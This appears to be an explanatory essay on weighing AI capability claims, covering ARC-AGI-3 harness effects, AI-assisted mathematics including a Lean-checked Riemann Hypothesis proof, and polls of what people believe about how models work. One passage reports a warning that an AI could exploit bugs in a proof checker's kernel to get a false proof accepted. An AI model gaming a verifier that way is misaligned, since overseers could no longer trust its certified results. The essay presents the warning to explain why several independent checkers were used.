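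OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had already explained why the harness might matter so much. When an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played with the official harness, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so it had to work out the game again. The model could still see past moves and brief notes, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. Preserving the reasoning and summarising old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to about a sixth.

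OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed an even larger effect on games that are not public. In those tests, the score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Keeping a better record of the game therefore probably contributed a good deal to the gain, alongside preserving private reasoning.

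The same model produced both columns, so the gap doesn't show that one version of Astra was more capable than another. The adapter contains general features that any developer can use and nothing about the games, so it didn't supply the solutions. The most likely explanation is that Astra often failed to retain its earlier conclusions with the Standard harness. In the terms Chomsky used for speakers, much of the failure was in performance rather than competence.

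The 62.7 per cent score is still valid, because the Standard harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The harness also gives all companies' models the same conditions. But the people who played the games could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so in that respect the adapter, which produced the 99.9 per cent score, allows a fairer comparison with people.

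With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the human baseline, which is the median among players who completed the level. Astra therefore played more efficiently than typical successful players, but this doesn't show that it was better than the best. ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones. ARC Prize also says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

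### Comparing like with like

After Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. A rise of 55 points in about two months on the same harness is strong evidence that the newer model was much better at these games, but the rise doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

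An earlier comparison, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, put Sol at 38.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent. OpenAI tested Sol itself on the public games, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on games it doesn't publish. The harness also differed, so the gap in scores can't be attributed to the models alone.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said in a response to OpenAI's results, quoted by The Decoder, that general settings available to all users are acceptable if testers report them along with the cost. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. An experiment with Duke University shows why. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Trying the same harness on a new task helps separate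 the model's contribution from that of the people who built the harness. Astra's adapter passes this test because it worked across many games that its designers hadn't built it for.

Some harnesses fall between these cases. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The harness supplies a method of investigation, but the model still has to discover the rules of each game. Zeng and colleagues report a score of 95.35 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, compared with 13.3 per cent in the official test. ARC Prize has not verified the result. The team reran games with scores below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better score, so part of the gain may come from the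 second attempt.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers could not run code.

Lin therefore recommends that capability claims specify the software around the model (the harness), its tools and the rule for picking tokens. They should also state the effort setting and the number of attempts. "GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" omits conditions that changed the score by more than a third. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 99.95 per cent for GPT-6, 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 and 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, without the harness used for each. Anyone choosing between these models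 would need to find out how each one kept track of the game before attributing a two-point difference to the models themselves.

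## Research mathematics in 2026 as a case

A proof's correctness does not depend on the harness or effort setting that produced it, or on how many attempts failed first, so mathematics is one of the best fields for testing capability claims. In 2026 language models began to settle questions that had been open for decades, although some results were checked much more thoroughly than others.

| Date | System | Result | Who or what checked it |
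|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Four of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Mathematicians, with Lean for three of the four |
| July 2025 | Several AI models | Five of six Olympiad problems | Mathematicians |
| 20 May 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model | Counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | Mathematicians, who soon improved on it |
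| 19 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, with Levent Alpöge | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Others, by the next morning |
| August 2026 | An unreleased version of Claude | A partial result about the Riemann zeta function | Two Anthropic mathematicians, and Lean |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations under an outside force | Lean, though critics say the code doesn't match the paper |
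| 6 October 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model | 722 manuscripts | Lean, for many of them |
| 20 November 2026 | Claude, with Alpöge | The Riemann Hypothesis | Lean and several independent checkers |

### From competition problems to open ones

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, and its problems are hard puzzles with known answers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that doing well there didn't necessarily mean doing well in research. In October 2025 OpenAI made an early claim of success in research, saying that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The design company ZURB recounts in a newsletter that the claim was discredited when Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős's problems, looked at the details. GPT-5 had found answers that were already in print.

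In May 2026, an OpenAI model produced a new result on a problem that Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, a point in the middle is one unit from 4 others. With a spacing of one fifth, it is one unit from 12 others, because five steps along one axis cover a distance of 1, and so do three steps along one axis and four along the other. For nearly 80 years mathematicians believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids, but the model found a better kind. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and says that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026) advises people to read the fine print, but also calls the result "clearly impressive".

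The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps whose formulas are polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map, from (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture is that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map whenever its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to look for an exception. The one he announced fit into a few lines of a tweet.

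Such an exception is much easier to check than to find. To check it, mathematicians compute the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the result by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next day.

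In August Anthropic asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann Hypothesis itself. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all those other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Claude soon stopped working on this conjecture and took up a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of those zeros have a real part of 1/2, and Howlett reports in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. Even 100 per cent would not have proved the conjecture, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0 per cent of the whole. There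 are infinitely many square numbers, for example, but their share of the whole numbers up to a given limit approaches zero as the limit rises.

### Navier–Stokes and the October release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down in finite time. In September Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, released proofs that a smooth outside force can make solutions to some fluid equations break down. On the same day OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem that includes such a force.

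A dispute over credit followed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". A proof checker can't settle a dispute like this. The Cambridge team also complained that OpenAI's Lean code for the same result doesn't correspond to its paper, which matters because a machine-checked proof supports only the statement in the code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on 20 November.

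On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, with a statement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. Many came with Lean proofs, and TNW reported that OpenAI had warned that those without them could contain errors.

One of the October results, known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, places the real parts of all the zeros in question between 1/8 and 7/8, whereas the Riemann Hypothesis places them all at 1/2. The position of the zeros limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For primes below a trillion, that estimate is about 37.6 billion, which is off by 38,262. If true, the Riemann Hypothesis guarantees an error of no more than about 1.1 million. Zeros with real parts near 7/8 would allow errors that grow roughly like x^(7/8), which for a trillion is about 32 billion, almost as large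 as the number of primes. The October result was still remarkable, because nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

### What the certificate covers

Alpöge announced his proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. His employer, Anthropic, had gone public the day before, in what Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls the largest stock market listing in history. In his note, Alpöge called the timing "horrible", said the proof had come together late on the previous Sunday, and denied the "obvious cynical view". The Lean check doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but without it, the fact that Anthropic stood to gain from the news would be a good reason to distrust the announcement.

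A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If Claude writes a wrong step, the kernel rejects it, however persuasive the step looks. But a file can pass this check and prove the wrong thing. If someone defined the zeta function as a function that is never zero, it would be true, and worthless, that all its zeros lie on a certain line. An author could also slip the conclusion in as an assumption. On 12 November, eight days before the announcement, the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, had published four criteria for trusting such a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that Alpöge's proof meets all of them:

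1. The statement is right. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained the Riemann Hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a lookalike.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, and two of those come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

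Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked the proof separately. According to a Japanese news report, Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof relies only on three assumptions that Lean users normally accept. One proof-checking program verified it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three.

On the day of the announcement, Aaronson (2026) warned in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that bugs in Lean's kernel had previously allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such bugs. He still bet that the proof would stand. Using several independently written checkers largely addresses his worry, because they are unlikely to share a bug. According to Understanding AI, the proof could be wrong only if all of them have unnoticed bugs. A mistake in Mathlib's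 definitions would also make it wrong, though many people have used those definitions for other work.

The certificate doesn't explain the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities end their statement by looking forward to work that will "help explain the new ideas". The certificate also covers only the Riemann Hypothesis, while Alpöge claims a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a similar statement about a wider family of functions. Sutherland's checks included some statements related to the generalized version.

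### A prose draft and a Lean proof

News reports often confuse the Lean code that Alpöge published with a machine-written prose draft that he has not released. The draft is the document with over 250,000 pages, but The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* describes the solution as "17 million lines of code, or 250,000 pages", and Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* says that the complete proof is over 250,000 pages long. Alpöge mentioned the draft in a footnote and said he had published only Lean because it would be inappropriate to post an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'", as Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes him.

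The prose draft and the Lean proof are easy to confuse, since 17.4 million lines of Lean would fill about 250,000 pages at 70 lines a page. But the certificate doesn't cover the prose. Reading the draft at 20 pages a day would take 34 years, and errors in it might have no bearing on the Lean proof.

### Who supplied the ideas

The proof derives from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the Riemann Hypothesis, about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov's method proves an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a fivefold zero at every solution, there are at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians usually show that a zero is repeated by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious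 equivalent of a derivative.

Alpöge and Claude imitate the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about a million when X is a trillion. In the note that thezvi quotes, Alpöge divides the credit roughly as follows.

| Contribution | Whose it was, by Alpöge's account |
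|---|---|
| The "Stepanov determinant", announced on 6 October | OpenAI |
| Combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting | Alpöge |
| Finding the right full setting to apply them in | Alpöge |
| Chaining theta lifts | "Us" |
| Making the chain √X long | Claude |
| Tens of other surprising steps near the end | Claude |
| Writing the proof in Lean | Both |

Press accounts disagree about who deserves credit for the chain of theta lifts. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the idea and Claude with the chain's length, while Freedom Bunker credits Claude with both. In Alpöge's own words, earlier ideas "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", which doesn't single out either of them.

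His account is the main evidence of how he and Claude divided the work, but he had a personal interest in getting credit for his part, and his employer had a commercial interest in Claude getting credit. He also admitted that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". A full record of the conversations would be better evidence.

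Steven Strogatz's comparison of Alpöge to a jockey on a fast horse fits this account well, because Alpöge was unusually well qualified to guide Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he was a prize-winning number theorist who said after graduating from Harvard in 2014 that his dream was to solve the Riemann Hypothesis. The blogger Poppastring makes a similar argument about the Jacobian counterexample, and complains that news coverage put the language model at the centre of a mathematician's work.

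The August result gives some idea of what Claude could do with much less help. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches, while the people at Anthropic did little more than tell it to "keep going". It produced what the Oxford mathematician James Maynard called a "genuinely interesting mathematical contribution", but not a proof of the hypothesis. Three months later, Claude helped find the proof with Alpöge choosing the direction, which suggests that his guidance mattered a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because the model may have changed and OpenAI had published its October results by then.

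Alpöge's account is therefore consistent with Marcus's argument for narrowing the scope of the result, which is that a general intelligence wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. But Claude was more than a typing aid. In August it found, with little human help, a new idea that number theorists wanted, and Alpöge says he couldn't keep up with it in November. Some credit also belongs to Mathlib, since people wrote most of the definitions and basic theorems the proof depends on.

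A human might also have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone. On the same day, mathematicians learned of an incomplete 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, his former thesis adviser at Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, though Masullo says it isn't fit to submit. If his proof holds up, the difference in speed would still be striking, since the timeline in Alpöge's note covers only six weeks.

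By December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided what this meant for its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". International Business Times reports that they also require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

### Parrots and new ideas

Aaronson called language models "stochastic parrots" as a joke, and had to add an update when readers took it as an insult to the models. The joke is fair criticism of one version of the parrot claim, that a language model only stitches together likely sequences of words. Lean can filter out invalid steps, but most valid steps don't lead to a proof. If a proof had 100 steps and ten valid choices at each, there would be 10^100 possible routes for a blind search. Something in the system had to favour useful steps, and evidently Claude did much of this. This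 version of the claim therefore needs revising.

The proof does not contradict other descriptions of language models. Claude still writes one token at a time, and the proof does not refute Bender's view that no performance makes a system intelligent.

Some mathematicians expected that proving the Riemann Hypothesis would require more than skilful use of existing tools. In March the Fields medallist Terence Tao said that it would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. Noam Brown of OpenAI said of GPT-6 Astra's results over the summer that the model "isn’t building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. If the Riemann proof used only familiar ideas, it would support Brown's more limited view of what the models do.

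It is too early to tell how new the mathematics is. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof uses many things that people had "toyed with" but never combined. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that his first impression of Alpöge and Claude's proof was different. The Algorithmic Bridge nevertheless concludes that Claude doesn't seem to have invented entirely new kinds of mathematics, relying partly on Alpöge's remark that the argument contains an astounding amount of mathematics. But that remark is about how much mathematics there is, not how new it is, and Alpöge also calls one of the starting ideas "new and shocking". Tao's second possibility, a new connection between areas, would fit a proof that applies Stepanov's method to theta lifts, but number theorists will have to read the argument before they can say whether it makes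 one.

A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* used Deep Blue's win over Kasparov to convey how historic OpenAI's September result was, whereas Marcus uses Deep Blue to argue that a spectacular success can be narrow. Marcus's argument applies less well to the Jacobian counterexample than to chess, because the model that found the counterexample, Claude Fable 5, is general-purpose. But The Week says that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude for the Riemann proof, and outsiders can't test how good that version is at anything else.

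### The question "why"

Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the release "garbled", and Conrad thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof without fully understanding it. In The Observer, Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. All four distinguish performance from understanding, and they want humans to have that understanding.

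Their complaint about the release is accurate, and Alpöge concedes much of it when he says that he intends to understand the argument and "write it properly". The same complaint had come up in August, when he announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere with a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called that paper "so poorly written", according to Quanta Magazine. Mathematicians also complained in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had a computer check nearly 2,000 cases to prove that four colours are enough for any map. But Appel and Haken understood why checking those cases was sufficient. Tao takes some comfort in there being a human author to consult about the Riemann proof, though this author can't yet answer every question.

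Cheng's helicopter comparison goes too far. A helicopter leaves no route for a climber to follow, but a Lean proof contains every step, and people can study it. Mathematicians have already studied other results from this year. They substantially improved OpenAI's unit-distance construction within weeks, and specialists had identified many of the ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof by late November. Maynard thinks the new proof, once people understand it properly, could rank among the "absolute pinnacles" of mathematics. Radziwiłł's objection may apply to the proof as released but not to the argument inside it. If nobody can shorten the 17 million lines into something a person can follow, his objection will look much stronger.

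### Fields without a proof checker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. He compares the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. On this view, a description of a model's mechanism cannot set a limit on its capabilities, at least where there is a test.

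He has a good argument about selection. When a company announces that a model has solved a famous problem, outsiders don't know how many others the model tried, so the company may just have found the famous problems that are easy for AI. People singled out the Riemann Hypothesis decades before anyone knew whether a language model could help with it, which makes it much better evidence of general mathematical ability than a problem picked afterwards. It is still a single problem, and an exceptional mathematician worked on it together with a model.

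How widely the methods apply depends on what counts as a definite test. A check in Lean covers every case of a theorem, takes minutes or hours, and is easy to repeat. Tests of software usually cover only some cases, so code can pass them and still be wrong. A medical treatment needs a trial that may take years. Claude could work through 650 failed ideas in August because it could find out quickly that they were wrong. If each had needed a six-month experiment, running them one after another would have taken 325 years.

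Someone also has to define success. Before Alpöge started, Mathlib already contained an exact statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts had vetted. No such statement exists of what makes a school policy good or a court judgment fair. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, and the proof does not rule this out.

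Mathematics also gives some idea of what happens without a reliable check. Aaronson noted on 20 November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn. The two groups may differ in other ways, since some kinds of mathematics are easier to write in Lean. Alpöge's two versions of the Riemann proof allow a closer comparison because they prove the same theorem. Mathematicians accepted the Lean version within a day. Had he released only the 250,000 pages of prose, they would have had little reason to believe him, even if every page was correct. A lawyer or doctor who gets a long, plausible answer from Claude usually has only the prose to judge it by.

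## What experts and the public believe about how the models work

People who can judge a chatbot's answer only by its prose may rely on some idea of how the chatbot produced it. In August 2025 the American organisations Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults on the subject, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They released the full data, and the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the responses to the questions about mechanism.

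Eighty-six per cent of respondents knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer knew what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

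The analysis counts the second answer as correct. Random guessing among the four answers would be right 25 per cent of the time, so the public did barely better than chance. Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27 per cent choosing the correct answer and 44 per cent choosing the database. That isn't very surprising, since a generated answer and a retrieved one look the same on the screen.

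Respondents were also asked how AI systems learn to write. Only 39 per cent said that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33 per cent thought programmers had written down rules and 23 per cent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Written rules and stock responses are a fair description of how ELIZA worked. Older people tended to choose written rules, and the youngest adults were the most likely to answer correctly.

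The database answer is partly right, because many chatbots can search the web and use what they find. But the model still writes its reply one token at a time, and that reply doesn't have to exist anywhere beforehand. The poll also didn't include the option that a chatbot works out its reply, so it can't show how many people think chatbots reason.

### Mechanism and trust

*How do people think AI works?* argues that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database are likely to trust them too much, because they take generated text for verified facts. This is plausible, but the post doesn't compare how much people who gave different answers trust chatbots. It also reports that 51 per cent of respondents knew that an AI system "hallucinates" when it makes things up. Another 21 per cent thought the word meant creating images in its mind, and 18 per cent thought it meant being overwhelmed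 by too many questions. Someone could get this question wrong and still know from experience that chatbots invent things, so it partly measures vocabulary. Non-users did slightly better than users, by 52 to 49 per cent, but the gap is too small to mean much in a poll of this size.

Believing that chatbots look up their answers in a database could lead people to overestimate their reliability and underestimate their ability to do anything new. A person who believes this might accept an invented citation, assuming it came from a database of real papers. The same person should expect a chatbot to fail at any problem that nobody has solved, because there would be no answer to look up.

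The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), at Elon University, surveyed 500 language-model users, most of whom used ChatGPT. It found that 49 per cent considered the models smarter than themselves, and 40 per cent said the model they used most acted, at least some of the time, as if it understood them. "Smarter" doesn't refer to a particular task or standard, so the first result measures a general impression rather than belief in a particular capability. The second doesn't show that 40 per cent believed the model understood them, since a person can say that a program acts as if it understands without believing that it does.

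In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29 per cent named chatbots, 8 per cent robots or science fiction, and only 3 per cent search engines. This doesn't contradict the Searchlight poll, because someone can think of ChatGPT first and still believe that it works by looking things up.

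### Does knowing more lower the estimate?

Weizenbaum thought that explaining a program made its magic crumble away. If he was right, people who know more about AI should be less impressed by it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) tested the related idea that knowledge of AI affects how willing people are to use it.

The researchers first surveyed four groups, and between 64 and 74 per cent of each group predicted that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more. They also surveyed 36 executives at a large European insurance company, and all of them said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more.

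The researchers then ran seven studies and generally found the opposite. In a comparison of 27 countries, those with less AI expertise were more receptive to AI. Undergraduates who knew less were more willing to use it for their assignments. In another study, people who knew less reported using AI more over the previous six months. Most of the studies measured knowledge with a test, either 25 questions that the researchers wrote or 17 that Claude and ChatGPT generated. "AI literacy" in this research covers technical concepts, good practice and regulation, so it is broader than knowing how the models work.

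Tully and colleagues attribute the link between low AI literacy and willingness to use AI to a sense that AI is magical. Someone who knows little about AI may think that a program needs a sense of humour to predict how funny people will find a joke, and feel awe that a machine has one. Someone who knows more can see how the program might do it by matching patterns, and finds it less magical. In the studies that measured them, feelings of magic and awe statistically accounted for the link.

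The last study best tests this explanation because the researchers varied the tasks. People who knew less were again more receptive when the tasks seemed to need distinctly human qualities, but they were less receptive than people who knew more when the tasks didn't. We'd expect this if a sense of magic were responsible, since few people feel awe when a machine does a calculation.

Although people with higher AI literacy were less willing to use AI, Tully and colleagues found that they generally rated it as more capable, even while finding it less magical. These studies support Weizenbaum's view that understanding how a machine works makes it seem less magical, but people can lose that sense of magic without lowering their estimate of what the machine can do.

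The American Marketing Association's summary of the research, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), suggests that advertising the "magic" of AI may lead consumers to overestimate it. That is possible, but it would be an effect of the advertising, since people with lower AI literacy in these studies rated AI as less capable to begin with.

The studies also don't show that learning how AI works would raise anyone's estimate, because the researchers tested what people already knew and didn't teach them anything. People who score well on such a test may differ in other ways, such as working with software or following AI news, that could explain their higher ratings.

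An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give half the participants an accurate account of next-token prediction and the other half an article about something else, then ask everyone how many of 100 specified tasks a particular model could do. Suppose the first group guesses 50 on average and the second guesses 65. If the model can do 80, the explanation made people's estimates less accurate. If it can do only 40, the explanation made them more accurate. Researchers couldn't distinguish these cases if they measured only how impressed people were.

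### Experts who know the mechanism

Specialists in language processing know how developers train language models but disagree about what the models can understand. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers in May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

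Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". That claim is close to a denial of Bender and Koller's octopus argument. Agreement rose to 67 per cent for a model that also had access to images or other data, and their argument would lead us to expect such a rise.

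The survey deliberately did not define "understand", and respondents were told to use the word as they thought the field should. Two people could therefore agree on everything a model did and still give different answers. Only 36 per cent agreed that text-only tests could, in principle, measure understanding. Some researchers apparently thought that a model could learn to understand language from text but that no text-only test could measure that understanding. Higher scores on such tests would give them little reason to change their minds about any particular model.

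The even split also depends on who answered. Agreement was 61 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Europe, so a group with two Americans for every European would average 51 per cent, while a group with equal numbers would average 46. Americans made up 58 per cent of the respondents but 35 per cent of the members of the field's professional association. Many respondents had found the survey through Twitter.

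Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict one another's answers. They predicted the split on understanding almost exactly, at 49 per cent, but greatly overestimated their peers' confidence in scaling, which means using existing methods with more data and computing power. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling would be enough "to practically solve any important real-world problem" in language processing, while the average prediction was 47 per cent. Someone who had learned the field's views from its public arguments would have made a similar overestimate.

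It is hard to say whether the 17 per cent were right. Language models improved greatly over the next four years, and scale was a large part of the reason. But developers also added long chains of thought, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and better harnesses, and it is debatable which of these count as methods that existed in 2022.

### The AAAI survey

The same ambiguity affects a more recent and much-quoted result, from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published with its March 2025 report on the future of the field. Of those who answered the relevant question, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents this as a result about language models,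 but the question covered all current approaches. A respondent could also expect scaling to fall short of general intelligence and still expect it to produce superhuman mathematicians, so the Riemann proof doesn't show that such a person was wrong.

The survey had 475 participants, about two-thirds of them in academia and about half in North America. They chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31 per cent answered the questions on robots and other embodied systems, and 36 per cent, or about 170 people, answered those on hype. The 76 per cent figure may likewise be based on answers from a minority of the participants, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

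In the questions on hype, 79 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter that reports this, interprets it to mean that people overrate AI. Someone who thought the public underrated AI would also have disagreed, but the chapter's interpretation is probably right for most respondents, since 74 per cent said in the next question that hype was driving the direction of research.

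Surveys like these are good evidence that experts disagree, and they can correct false impressions of what most experts think. They don't show which side is right. If 76 per cent of researchers doubt that current methods can reach some goal, that is a reason to take the doubt seriously, but how strong a reason depends on how well such researchers have predicted progress before.

### Forecasts and what happened

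Experts' beliefs about progress can be checked when they make forecasts with dates. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and others, said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was underestimating progress. This is a reason not to rely heavily on experts' doubts about what models will soon be able to do. It is a weaker reason when the doubts are about abilities that benchmarks measure badly, and many experts expected faster progress than the median expert did.

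The Riemann Hypothesis is a more extreme example. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the expected date for a resolution was about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement, and had been in the 2040s as late as July. thezvi points out that many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far from 2026.

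A forecast date like this is usually a median, so forecasters see an even chance of the event happening sooner. An even chance over nine years is about 7 per cent a year if the chance is the same every year. A proof in 2026 was therefore surprising but consistent with the forecast. Judging how good the forecasters are would take many such questions. The forecast also doesn't show why people thought a proof was far off. Some may have doubted that a next-token predictor could find one, while others may have expected a problem unsolved since 1859 to take longer.

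Claude did worse than the forecasters. In an exchange that thezvi describes, it gave an attempt of this kind a 0.05 per cent chance of succeeding within 40 days, and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". At 7 per cent a year, the chance of a proof from anyone in 40 days would be about 0.8 per cent. The biggest mistake Claude later listed was not treating the question itself as a sign that somebody might already have a proof. Another possible reason is that much of Claude's training text about language models described older, weaker ones. A model's claims about what models can do need checking as much as its account of how it adds two numbers.

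P versus NP, another famous open problem, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. After the announcement, traders on a prediction market raised the odds that someone would resolve it before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50 in about a week. thezvi calls this an overreaction, but also thinks that 5 per cent had been too low.

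## How to read a capability claim

After the Riemann proof, traders betting on P versus NP had to judge how much one result tells us about the next. Readers face a similar problem whenever a company announces what its new model can do, usually with less information. Seven questions help:

1. What did the system do, and is that the ability the claim names?
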